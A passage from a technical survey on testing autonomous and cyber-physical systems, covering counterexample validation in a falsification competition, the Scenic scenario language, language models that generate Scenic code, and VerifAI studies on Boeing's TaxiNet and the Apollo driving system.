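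- CRLFal and FlexiFal ran only in the fixed format, and the free-format table repeats their numbers. This is legitimate, because step signals are allowed there too, but the two entries are one experiment.
- CRLFal's failures might have become successes with 1,500 simulations per attempt instead of 100.
- Ψ-TaLiRo's main optimizer shares one budget among all the requirements of a model, which leaves 150 simulations per gearbox requirement on average. It never broke AT1 in the free format, whereas Part-X, another optimizer in the same toolbox, broke it in all ten attempts after 35 simulations on average.

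### Checking the counterexamples

Until 2021, the competition relied on each team's own count of its successes. That year, Ernst and colleagues began collecting the teams' inputs and rerunning them on reference models. Their validator checks that each input stays within the allowed range and violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict.

The first round revealed many small errors. One file gave the brake's maximum as 350 instead of 325, Breach's team had copied a formula wrongly, and the validator itself had wrong bounds for AT6c. Changing the Matlab version also altered results, by about one part in ten billion or less. Because of such numerical differences, Ernst and colleagues accepted a reported violation even if its recomputed robustness was slightly positive. The tolerance for AT1 was 1.2 miles per hour, so the near miss from the running example,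 which passes by 0.4, would have counted as a counterexample if a tool had reported it as one.

FalCAuN had the largest discrepancies. The validator confirmed 12 of its 46 reported violations of AT6a, none of 49 for AT6b and none of 77 for AT6c. On average, these runs met the requirement by a margin of about 18, when the tolerance was 1. The discrepancies arose because FalCAuN checked signals only at separate moments, which could be seconds apart. AT6b, for example, limits the car's speed only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. If the engine briefly exceeded that limit between two of these moments, FalCAuN missed it and reported a violation when the car went too fast, even though the run satisfied the requirement. The current version accounts for highs and lows between the moments, but this doesn't help when a formula has nested time operators. In 2026 the validator still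 could not confirm FalCAuN's results for CC4, which has three levels of nesting.

A disagreement over the fuel controller had a more trivial cause, the rounding of input values. One of the controller's requirements applies only while the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees, and the validator rejected some inputs from ARIsTEO and ATheNA because they contained exactly 61.2. The original values were slightly lower, but the file format had rounded them up to keep the files small. Khandait and colleagues judged that both the validator and the participants were right.

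The validator can also wrongly reject a counterexample. In 2025 it rejected ARIsTEO's and ATheNA's results on the magnet, but manual inspection confirmed the counterexamples. The validator's developer no longer took part in the competition, and the organizers did not have time to find the bug. In 2026 the validator did not yet support the F-16 or the synthetic models, so the only evidence for counterexamples on those models is the teams' own reports.

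### What the benchmarks say about industrial systems

The competition measures how quickly a tool finds failures that mostly exist by design. For the fuel controller, the organizers chose limits that make falsification feasible but reasonably hard. For the five cars, they constructed artificial requirements to study the effect of complicated formulas. An engineer at a car company doesn't know whether a violation exists, and a mature product may have only very rare ones. AT1 is the benchmark closest to this situation, and the tools' results on it range from finding a violation in one simulation to never finding one.

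The models are also small. They have one or two input signals or a few starting values, their runs last between 10 and 100 seconds, and none includes a camera. Only one model has other traffic, a line of four cars that follow the first one automatically. Ernst and colleagues wanted larger models with more inputs, but size alone would not make the competition harder. The 2021 competition included a relatively large wind-turbine model with runs of 630 seconds, and in the fixed format all five tools with results needed fewer than ten simulations on average to falsify each of its first three requirements.

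These results suggest trying random sampling and a few extreme inputs first, since they take little effort and are enough for many of the benchmark requirements. For the rest, the tools' rankings change so much with the requirement and the shape of the input that an engineer would do better to test two or three different kinds of tool on the actual system, with equal budgets, than to rely on the competition's tables.

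## Describing test scenarios as probabilistic programs: Scenic

In the competition's models, a search can vary each input value separately, but a street scene contains many objects whose positions depend on one another. Fremont, Kim and colleagues point out in *Scenic* (2020) that if a test generator places 12 cars at random, some will face sideways and some will overlap. The headings alone make nearly all such scenes useless. A random heading has a one in 18 chance of being within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic, so the chance that all 12 cars face roughly the right way is $1/18^{12}$, or about one in a quadrillion. A search over these scenes would find many crashes, but many of them would involve cars that overlapped from the start.

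Scenic is a programming language for describing plausible scenes. A Scenic program, called a scenario program, defines a probability distribution over scenes and the behavior of the agents in them. A simulator then runs scenes drawn from this distribution. Fremont and colleagues have connected Scenic to driving simulators, to a robotics simulator in which a Mars rover must get past rocks, and to the flight simulator X-Plane, where they tested an aircraft navigation system from Boeing.

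### A program, line by line

The following program describes a badly parked car that pulls out in front of an approaching vehicle. It adapts examples from Fremont and colleagues and from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) to the current syntax.

```
param map = localPath('Town05.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

ego = new Car with viewAngle 80 deg
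spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut()
require (distance from ego to parked) > 20
```

- The first two lines load a road map and a library that defines lanes, curbs and cars.
- `ego` is the vehicle under test. The line gives no position, so the library's default applies: a random point on the road, facing in the direction of traffic.
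- `spot` is a random point on the curb on the ego's side of the road, within its 80-degree field of view. The ego is therefore behind the parked car.
- `tilt` is an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to the left or right with equal probability.
- `parked` is the other car. The phrase `left of spot by 0.5` leaves half a meter between the curb and the side of the car. The position of the car's center then depends on its width, which depends on its model. Scenic works out the order in which to compute these values.
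- `require` discards any scene in which the two cars start within 20 meters of each other.

The definition of `PullOut` goes above the line that uses it:

```
behavior PullOut():
    while (distance from self to ego) > 15:
        wait
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(laneToFollow=ego.lane)
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Object) < 5:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

The parked car waits until the ego is within 15 meters and then drives into the ego's lane. At every time step, Scenic checks the condition after `interrupt when`. If any object is within 5 meters, the car brakes fully for that step, so it may stop halfway across the lane. Once the object is farther away, the car resumes following the lane.

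The program gives the ego no behavior because the controller under test drives it. At each time step, Scenic sends the other agents' actions to the simulator and reads back the new state, so the parked car can react to the ego. If the parked car pulled out at a fixed time, a controller that approached slowly might never encounter it.

### The distribution that the program defines

Let $p_0(s)$ be the probability density of scene $s$ if Scenic ignored all conditions. The program defines the distribution

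$$p(s) = \begin{cases} p_0(s)/Z & \text{if } s \text{ meets every condition} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the probability that a scene drawn from $p_0$ meets every condition. For example, if $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires $x > 0.5$, the result is uniform between 0.5 and 1.

By default, objects must not overlap, must lie within the allowed area, and must be visible from the ego unless the author switches this off. These conditions can unintentionally change the distribution. Suppose the parked car is 4.5 meters long and 2 meters wide, its center is 1.5 meters from the curb, and the allowed area ends at the curb. At any tilt above about 13.6 degrees, one corner sticks out over the curb and Scenic discards the scene. The program specifies angles up to 20 degrees but never produces one above about 13.6. Increasing the gap between the car and the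 curb from 0.5 meters to 1 meter would fix this.

Each draw from a Scenic program with moving agents consists of a starting scene and a policy, which is a rule that chooses the agents' actions at each step based on everything that has happened so far. The trajectories also depend on the simulator's physics and the controller under test, so the same program gives different trajectories for different controllers.

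### Sampling and its cost

Scenic uses rejection sampling. It draws a scene from $p_0$, checks the conditions, and starts again if any of them fails. The average number of draws per accepted scene is $1/Z$. If a condition holds in 2% of draws, one scene takes 50 draws on average, and about one scene in 20 takes 149 or more. With two independent conditions that each hold in 2% of draws, the average rises to 2,500.

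Before sampling, Scenic uses the geometry of the map to remove positions that cannot work, which is called pruning. Fremont and colleagues describe four kinds:

- **Containment.** A car's center cannot be closer to the edge of the road than half the car's width. On a road 8 meters wide, this rules out a quarter of the positions for a car 2 meters wide.
- **Orientation.** If two cars must face each other within 50 meters, Scenic keeps only stretches of road that have oncoming traffic within that distance.
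- **Size.** If a scene needs three lanes of cars side by side, Scenic excludes narrow roads that have no other road nearby.
- **Reachability.** If a car must enter an intersection within 10 seconds and can drive at most 12 meters per second, it has to start within 120 meters of one.

Pruning removes only positions that would have led to a rejection, so it doesn't change the distribution. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, it sometimes reduced the number of draws by a factor of three or more. All the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds.

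In *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search*, Babikian, Semeráth and Varró (2023) argue that Scenic's sampling does not scale well enough for the systematic testing that road-safety standards call for. Their tool converts relations such as "behind" and "close to" into numerical constraints and searches for a scene that satisfies them, much as falsification tools minimize robustness. Before searching, it also detects some contradictory conditions, on which rejection sampling would never finish. But because an optimizer doesn't produce scenes with the probabilities that a Scenic program specifies, its scenes can be used to find failures but not, without correction, to estimate how often they occur.

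### Soft conditions and conditions over time

Fremont and colleagues call a `require` condition a hard requirement. A soft one, such as `require[0.5]`, only has to hold in at least half of the scenes. This is useful for training data, for instance to make sure that a rare situation appears often enough. Scenic enforces a soft condition with probability $p$ and otherwise ignores it. If the condition would hold in a fraction $q$ of scenes anyway, it then holds in

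$$p + (1-p)\,q$$

of them. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.02$, this is 51%. The formula assumes that the sampler decides once per scene whether to enforce the condition and keeps to that decision while it redraws. If it decided again for every draw, most draws with the condition enforced would fail, and the condition would hold in only about 4% of the accepted scenes.

Conditions can also refer to time. A `require always` condition must hold at every step of the simulation, and a `require eventually` condition must hold at some step. These conditions take longer to check because Scenic has to simulate a scene to find out whether it meets them. If a condition holds in 2% of runs, Scenic needs on average 50 simulations per accepted run instead of 50 quick geometric checks.

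A Scenic condition determines which runs count as valid tests, while the requirement under test determines which of those runs the system fails. If an engineer wrote "the ego never comes within 1 meter of the parked car" as a `require always` condition, Scenic would discard every run with a collision, and the campaign would find no failures however bad the controller was.

### Building larger scenarios

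Authors can save a scenario under a name and use it in others. With a scenario called `ParkedCar`, the line `do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(0.5)` places two parked cars in the same scene, the second half a meter from the curb. Scenarios can also run one after another, or Scenic can choose among them at random:

```
do choose {RedLightRunner: 2, Jaywalker: 1, ParkedCar: 1}
```

In this example, a car runs a red light in half of the cases. Scenic chooses only among scenarios that are possible at the ego vehicle's current location, so the share rises to two thirds on a road with no room to park.

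An author can also start from a single scene, such as one where the system is known to fail. The `mutate` statement adds random noise to the objects' positions and headings, with standard deviations of 1 meter and 5 degrees by default. The author can then test whether the system also fails in similar scenes.

### Version 3

The 2020 version of Scenic is two-dimensional. Every object is a rectangle with one heading, and an object counts as visible if it lies within the viewer's range and viewing angle, even if a truck blocks the view. Version 3 gives objects three-dimensional shapes that can pitch and roll as well as turn, and its visibility check accounts for obstacles. A program can therefore require the ego to have a clear view of the parked car, or test what happens when a truck hides the car until the last moment. Version 3 also requires `new` before each object a program creates, so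 older programs need editing.

### Scenic and OpenSCENARIO

*David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the industry body ASAM, among the widely used formats for exchanging scenarios. The standard's older branch uses XML files that list the vehicles, their starting positions and their actions. Each action has a trigger, such as "when the ego is within 15 meters".

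Babikian and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail in scenarios. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a car pulls out close to the ego". A logical scenario gives ranges for the numbers, sometimes with probabilities, and a concrete scenario fixes every number. An OpenSCENARIO XML file usually describes a concrete scenario, so it is convenient for giving another company or a regulator exactly the same test. A Scenic program describes a logical scenario with probabilities, so it is better suited to a campaign that needs thousands of sensible variations.

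Version 2 of OpenSCENARIO, from 2022, is closer to Scenic. It is a programming language with constraints and reusable scenarios, and it was developed from an earlier language, M-SDL. According to Fremont and colleagues, Scenic differs from M-SDL in three ways: it describes geometry at a higher level, it is not limited to driving, and its programs always define a probability distribution, which is optional in M-SDL.

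### The car-detection experiments

*Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2019) describes the language's first experiments, which used it to test and retrain SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in images. The video game Grand Theft Auto V rendered the scenes, and the experiments did not involve a closed loop. The researchers measured precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of actual cars that the network finds.

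The researchers trained the network on 4,000 images from general scenarios with one to four cars, then fixed the time and weather in the programs to generate test sets. Precision fell from 85.7% at noon in sunshine to 72.8% at midnight in rain, while recall fell from 94.3% to 92.8%. In the dark and rain, the network missed hardly any more cars but drew many more false boxes. The researchers suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since their default weather settings made rain less likely than sunshine.

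In the next experiment, the researchers trained the network on a rare case, one car partly hiding another. They generated images of such pairs with a seven-line Scenic program and used them to replace some of the images in a training set, keeping its size constant. They did this for two training sets, one of 5,000 images chosen at random from "Driving in the Matrix", an existing collection made with the same game, and one of 1,000 images from their own general two-car program. The table gives averages over eight training runs, in percent.

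| Training images | Ordinary scenes: precision | Ordinary scenes: recall | Overlapping cars: precision | Overlapping cars: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Driving in the Matrix" | 72.9 | 37.1 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Same, with 5% replaced | 73.1 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| General two-car program | 96.5 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 82.1 |
| Same, with 20% replaced | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 89.7 |

The network improved on overlapping cars and did no worse on ordinary scenes. The two-car result is the stronger evidence because all the images came from Scenic programs and differed mainly in how the cars were arranged. In the "Matrix" experiment, the replacement images came from the same program as the overlapping test images, so the network may have improved partly by adapting to that program's style. Both experiments tested the network only on rendered images, so they don't show how much it would improve on photographs.

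The researchers also investigated a single image in which the network had mistaken one car for three. They wrote variations of the scene that changed one or two features at a time. Changing the car's model and color raised precision to 80.3%, while changing only the background left it at 50.5%. Further variations suggested that the network did poorly on cars close to the camera. Replacing a tenth of the general training set with images of close cars raised precision on a general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%. Replacing that tenth instead with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7%, probably because the network overfit to that image.

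### Language models that write Scenic code

Few test engineers know Scenic, and many useful scenarios already exist as text in crash reports and regulations, so several groups have used language models to translate such text into Scenic programs. The generated program may not run, or it may run but describe a different scenario from the one in the text.

ScenicNL, from 2024, combines several prompts and uses error messages from the Scenic compiler to correct the code it writes. According to Bauerfeind and colleagues, its developers reported that 90% of the programs it wrote from Californian crash reports were syntactically correct. In a later comparison on 100 crash cases, about 80% of ScenicNL's programs compiled, compared with 9% for a model given only the task. A program with correct syntax may still fail to produce a working simulation, for instance because it specifies a position that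 isn't on the map. In the same comparison, 99.9% of the programs from a small model fine-tuned on Scenic code compiled, but only 58.7% produced a valid simulation.

#### Small models against large ones

Bauerfeind and colleagues tested 13 language models on 30 descriptions. None of GPT-4o's programs compiled without examples. With three example programs in the prompt, 20% of its programs produced a simulation. Choosing three examples similar to the task raised this to 60%, and adding reasoning steps and documentation raised it to 70%. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 14 billion parameters that can run on a local computer, reached 77% with only the similar examples.

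Eleven researchers then rated the results of five models. GPT-4o scored 52.8 out of 100 and the 14-billion-parameter model about 46, while the human-written reference programs scored 93.8. The 14-billion-parameter model had produced more working simulations than GPT-4o, 23 compared with 20. If programs that failed to run counted as zero, its working simulations averaged about 61 and GPT-4o's about 79, so they matched the descriptions less well. A 1.5-billion-parameter version also produced more working simulations than GPT-4o, with 21, but these often left out key elements or added unwanted ones.

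#### Chat2Scenic

*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used harder descriptions of 123 scenarios from United Nations vehicle regulations, American crash data and a driving benchmark. The tool first splits a description into parts, such as the road layout, the ego and each other road user. A language model then writes the code for one part at a time, with the code so far and similar examples in the prompt. The table shows how many programs ran, how well a human evaluator judged those programs to match their descriptions, and the product of the two.

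| Method and model | Programs that ran | Match, if it ran | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic, Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4% | 76.1% | 58.2% |
| Chat2Scenic, Gemini 3 Pro | 60.2% | 73.5% | 44.2% |
| Chat2Scenic, DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 14.6% | 78.3% | 11.5% |
| Chat2Scenic, Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters) | 1.6% | 58.3% | 0.9% |
| ChatScene, Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1% | 36.7% | 11.0% |
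| NL2Scenic, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 66.8% | 10.9% |

ChatScene assembles programs from stored pieces of code. Bauerfeind and colleagues built a tool called NL2Scenic. Chat2Scenic with Gemini 3 Flash achieved a 91% match for the road but only 58% for moving objects. This is a serious weakness, because the danger in a scenario often comes from the movements of other road users.

The two studies got different results for small models, probably because their tests differed. In Chat2Scenic, five open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters almost never produced a program that ran. Bauerfeind and colleagues took their examples and test cases from the same collection of 146 programs, which all follow one layout, so a model could often adapt a similar program. The regulations are less like the available examples, and small models may also handle Chat2Scenic's long prompts poorly. A small local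 model might therefore be enough to vary existing scenarios, but new scenarios call for a stronger one. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested, so higher success rates are probably possible now.

#### Letting templates write the code

Another approach uses the language model only to extract the scenario's details, not to write code. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, gave GPT-4o mini the text and sketch of a crash report and had it fill in a form with fixed fields for the weather, the road and each vehicle's behavior and relative position. Templates then turned the form into a Scenic program. The model's entries were 100% correct for weather and roads and 98% correct for the vehicles' movements when checked against forms that people had filled in.

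Using templates avoids most syntax errors but limits what a program can describe. The templates cover only straight roads, curves, intersections and T-intersections. A crash report may also omit details such as a car's speed. Safa and colleagues fill these gaps with default values and probability distributions, so these parts of the scenario come from the template and not from the crash.

### Situations that nobody wrote down

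The person or language model that writes a Scenic program decides what can happen in it. In the parked-car program, no pedestrian steps out from behind the car and no door opens. These events have probability zero, so drawing more scenes won't produce them. A controller that passes every test has been tested only on situations that the program can generate.

Whoever writes a Scenic program also decides how likely its events are. Fremont and colleagues tested a driving program in the CARLA simulator on a right turn during which another car runs a red light. The two cars were required to stay more than 5 meters apart. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the driving program violated this requirement about 21% and 17% of the time. These failure rates assume that another car runs the light, at a speed chosen uniformly between 5 and 12 meters per second. If that happened in one of every 10,000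 real turns and the 21% rate held, this kind of failure would occur about once in 48,000 turns.

Scenario writers can base some of their choices on data. The car colors in the detection experiments followed real statistics, and Scenic can draw the distances between cars from a distribution learned from traffic recordings. Crash reports can suggest events that a writer would not have thought of, but only ones that have already happened. Writers can also leave a value open for a search tool such as VerifAI to choose. This helps the tool concentrate on dangerous values, but it cannot add objects that the program does not include, such as a pedestrian.

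## Finding failures caused by learned perception: VerifAI

A Scenic program describes a scene by its objects, but a system with a camera receives only pixels. Searching directly over pixels is impractical. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) points out that a color image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255, so there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible images. Nearly all of them look like static rather than a real scene. A search would also need the correct interpretation of each image, which no formula defines.

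Adversarial attacks can find images that a network gets wrong, but Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argue in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that not every such image leads to harm when the network is part of a larger system.

The alternative is to search a semantic feature space, which is a list of meaningful quantities, such as the weather, the time of day and each object's position, with a range for each. The search picks a value from each range, and a simulator renders the scene as an image. The rest of the loop then runs as usual, and the monitor evaluates the whole trajectory.

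A small example from the 2017 paper has three features, each scaled from 0 to 1: the sideways position of a car on a desert road, its distance from the camera, and the brightness of the picture. The point (0, 0, 0) is a dark picture with the car close by on the left. The researchers tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 points each. AlexNet missed more cars, especially in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data included too few pictures of cars there.

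### Compositional falsification

Since many network errors do no harm, it helps to know where an error could matter before looking for one. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia find this out by temporarily replacing the network with two artificial detectors:

1. Run the loop with a perfect detector and map the starting conditions for which the machine meets its requirement. Any failure at this stage is the fault of the rest of the system.
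2. Make the same map with a detector that is always wrong.
3. Keep the conditions that pass with the perfect detector and fail with the wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty, $U_{rou} = U^{+}_{\varphi} \setminus U^{-}_{\varphi}$, where $U^{+}_{\varphi}$ and $U^{-}_{\varphi}$ are the sets of passing conditions from the first two steps.
4. Search the semantic features for images from this region that the real network misclassifies. This step needs only the network and a way to generate images.
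5. Simulate the full system with those images and report the runs that violate the requirement.

The researchers tested an automatic emergency brake in a Simulink model of a car. Its radar measures distances up to 30 meters. For anything farther away, the system relies on a camera and AlexNet, and goes into warning mode if they detect an obstacle. The car's starting speed could vary from 0 to 40 miles per hour and its distance to a stationary car from 0 to 60 meters. The requirement was that the two cars never collide.

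One point in the region of uncertainty was a speed of 25 miles per hour at a distance of 40 meters. The map of AlexNet's errors suggested the network would miss a dimly lit car in the middle of the road at this distance. The full simulation with such a picture had a robustness of −24.60. Robustness here is the smallest distance to the obstacle, so the simulated car continued 24.6 meters past the point of impact. The table shows this run and seven others.

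| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | AlexNet's result | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | missed the car | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | missed the car | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | detected the car | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | missed the car | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | detected the car | 12.41 |
| 25 | 45 | missed the car | 7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | missed the car | 9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | missed the car | 7.40 |

For the two runs with detection, the researchers moved the stationary car to one side of the picture and changed nothing else. The brake then worked, so the network's error had caused the crashes. In the last three runs, the same kind of error was harmless. Inception-v3 also made a harmless error when it missed a car less than 5 meters away, because the brake uses the radar and not the camera at that distance.

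In a second experiment, a car in a different simulator had to brake for cows. Its network had reached 95% accuracy on a validation set. The researchers skipped the two artificial detectors and searched directly over the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image. They found a cluster of misclassified images, and most of the images they then tried in simulation led to a collision.

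The method assumes that the worst possible detector is one that is always wrong. But a detector that switches between right and wrong might cause a crash under conditions where neither artificial detector does. Those conditions lie outside the region of uncertainty, so the search would skip them.

### How VerifAI works

The same research group at Berkeley built VerifAI, a toolkit for searching semantic feature spaces. The user can define the space in Python or with a Scenic program that leaves some values open. In the Python example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* guide, each traffic cone's position may shift by up to 0.25 in each direction.

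VerifAI's search methods, called samplers, are active if they use the results of earlier runs and passive if they don't. The *Search Techniques* page of its documentation lists random and Halton sampling as passive, and cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimization as active.

Halton sampling is quasi-random, like Breach's early samples. To get the $i$-th value of a feature, it writes $i$ in a prime base, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100, so the first four values are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each new value falls in a gap between earlier ones. A second feature uses base 3, a third base 5, and so on.

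The cross-entropy sampler divides each feature's range into equal buckets and shifts probability toward the buckets that produce counterexamples. It can end up sampling only a small part of the space. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, therefore added a sampler that treats the buckets as a multi-armed bandit problem. For each feature, it picks the bucket $j$ with the highest

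$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}}$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of the bucket's runs that were counterexamples, $T_j$ is the number of those runs, and $t$ is the number of runs so far. Suppose that after 100 runs, one bucket has produced 20 counterexamples in 50 tries and another none in 5. Their scores are about 0.83 and 1.36, so the sampler tries the neglected bucket. If that bucket has still produced nothing after 20 tries, its score is down to about 0.69 and the sampler returns to the first one. Because it scores each feature separately, it may be slow to find a failure that needs a particular combination, such as rain in the early morning.

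Viswanadha and colleagues compared samplers on seven driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator, with 30 minutes for each. The bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton sampling. It found slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but they were more varied. Running five simulators in parallel produced 2.7 to 5 times as many simulations.

VerifAI scores each run by its robustness or with the user's own code. It then saves the run's features and score in the error table if the run is a counterexample and in the safe table otherwise. Engineers can look for patterns in the error table, for instance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which numerical features vary most. For features without an order, such as car models, VerifAI reports the most frequent values.

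In the test with the broken-down vehicle and traffic cones, Dreossi and colleagues also let the search vary that vehicle's color. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car under test then changed lanes too late and crashed.

### The Boeing taxiing study

The most thorough published use of VerifAI is on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centerline and its heading relative to that line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

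Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing at first gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they didn't know where its weak points might be. They later repeated the experiments with a copy they had trained themselves and got similar results. The published numbers come from these later experiments.

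Their Scenic program varied six features: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its distance from the centerline, its heading, the time of day, the type of clouds and the amount of rain. The aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline and up to 30 degrees off course, at a time between 6 am and 6 pm. Since it often started outside the 1.5-meter limit, the researchers weakened the requirement. The aircraft had to get within the limit in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run:

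$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}\,(\text{distance from centerline} \le 1.5)$$

In more than 4,000 randomly sampled runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them, and explaining them was harder.

#### Causes of the failures

Fremont and colleagues plotted robustness against each feature. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 meters along. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and in the simulator's images the crossing hid the centerline and edge markings.

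A third pattern was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under the clouds. Too much light could not be the reason, because TaxiNet worked very well at noon. However, the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and clouds made the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, the researchers ran a clear day twice, once normally and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Without shadows, the afternoon's large swings in performance disappeared.

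They also reran the counterexamples using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. All of these runs met the requirement, so the network caused every failure, not the steering controller.

#### Retraining the network

The researchers then trained new versions of the network on images from Scenic programs, with the same number of images as before. They tested each version in the original scenario.

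| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton samples from the test scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The new images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Part of the improvement may come from training and testing the networks on the same scenario. The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing but still strayed several meters from the centerline there. It did worse than the other two new versions on the rest of the runway.

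Adding failure cases to an existing training set worked less well. The researchers started from the version trained on random samples, added 20% more images and continued training. After this, 85% of runs met the requirement when the added images were random, 82% when they came from conditions where the cross-entropy sampler had found failures, and 73% when they showed the crossing.

Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy. The rate also depends on the scenario, and few real aircraft would start 8 meters off the centerline and 30 degrees off course.

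### Requirements with priorities

A car in traffic has many requirements, and sometimes it cannot meet them all. If a scooter rider falls in front of it, the car may have to leave its lane to avoid hitting the rider. If all the requirements were joined with "and", a jerky ride would be a counterexample just as much as a collision.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced rulebooks, which are sets of rules ordered by importance, where some pairs can be left unranked. Viswanadha and colleagues use this order to compare counterexamples. Run $x$ is more serious than run $y$ if, for every rule on which $y$ has the lower robustness, $x$ has the lower robustness on some more important rule. For example, a smooth run that ends in a collision is more serious than a safe but jerky one if avoiding collisions outranks comfort. If the two rules are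 unranked, neither run is more serious, and the sampler keeps both.

The bandit sampler then favors buckets that have produced the most serious counterexamples so far. Viswanadha and colleagues tested this at an intersection with five other cars, using one rule per car that required staying at least 5 meters away from it. With priorities, the sampler found a run that broke four rules at once, compared with three without priorities. With parallel simulators, those numbers rose to five and four. The cross-entropy sampler found no counterexamples when a run had to break all five rules to count as one. This comparison changed both the sampler and the objective, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

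Priorities can also change during a run. Chang, Xu and colleagues, in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, give the example of a stalled car in the lane ahead. Staying in the lane matters more while the stalled car is far away, but avoiding a collision matters more once it is close. Their method uses a separate sampler for each stage. It also gives each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of less important rules, and adds up the weights of the broken rules. With one top rule, two equal rules below it and one at the bottom, the weights are 8, 2, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule therefore counts for more than breaking all the others combined.

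### Testing the Apollo driving system

Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, applied multi-objective falsification to Apollo 6.0, an open-source driving system. They wrote ten scenarios based on a report by the American road-safety agency and ran most of them for 30 minutes with each of two samplers. They checked four conditions:

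- The center of the car stays at least 5 meters from the center of every other vehicle.
- At current speeds, the car is always at least 2 seconds away from breaking the first condition.
- The car moves at least 11 meters from its starting point.
- On average, it stays within half a meter of the center of its lane.

The table gives the Halton sampling results for the first two conditions in five of the scenarios. When a scenario included pedestrians, the researchers applied the same distances to them.

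| Scenario | Simulations | Closer than 5 meters | Less than 2 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 56 | 9 | 11 |
| Parallel parking between cars | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 61 | 54 | 54 |
| Crossing an intersection while an oncoming car turns left | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning left while a pedestrian crosses | 60 | 5 | 6 |

Some of these numbers reflect the conditions more than Apollo's driving. A car that parks beside others will normally come within 5 meters of their centers, so the violations in the parking scenario don't indicate danger. Zero violations aren't clear evidence of safety either, because Apollo got stuck at stop signs in several intersection scenarios, and a car that drives 11 meters to a stop sign and stays there can meet all four conditions.

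In the recorded runs, Apollo ran into the car it was following and sometimes stopped far beyond the line at an intersection. It also drove on as if pedestrians were not there, although its own display showed them, which suggests that the fault lay in planning, not in perception. In other runs, the car hardly moved because of a fault in the test setup: the software interface had failed to send Apollo a route.

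The bandit sampler did not find significantly more violations than Halton sampling, and it left larger parts of the feature space untested in all eight scenarios where the researchers measured this. They report that violations were spread roughly evenly over the space in many scenarios, which leaves an active sampler little to learn. The bandit sampler also had fewer than 65 simulations per scenario to learn from.

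### The ScenicRules benchmark

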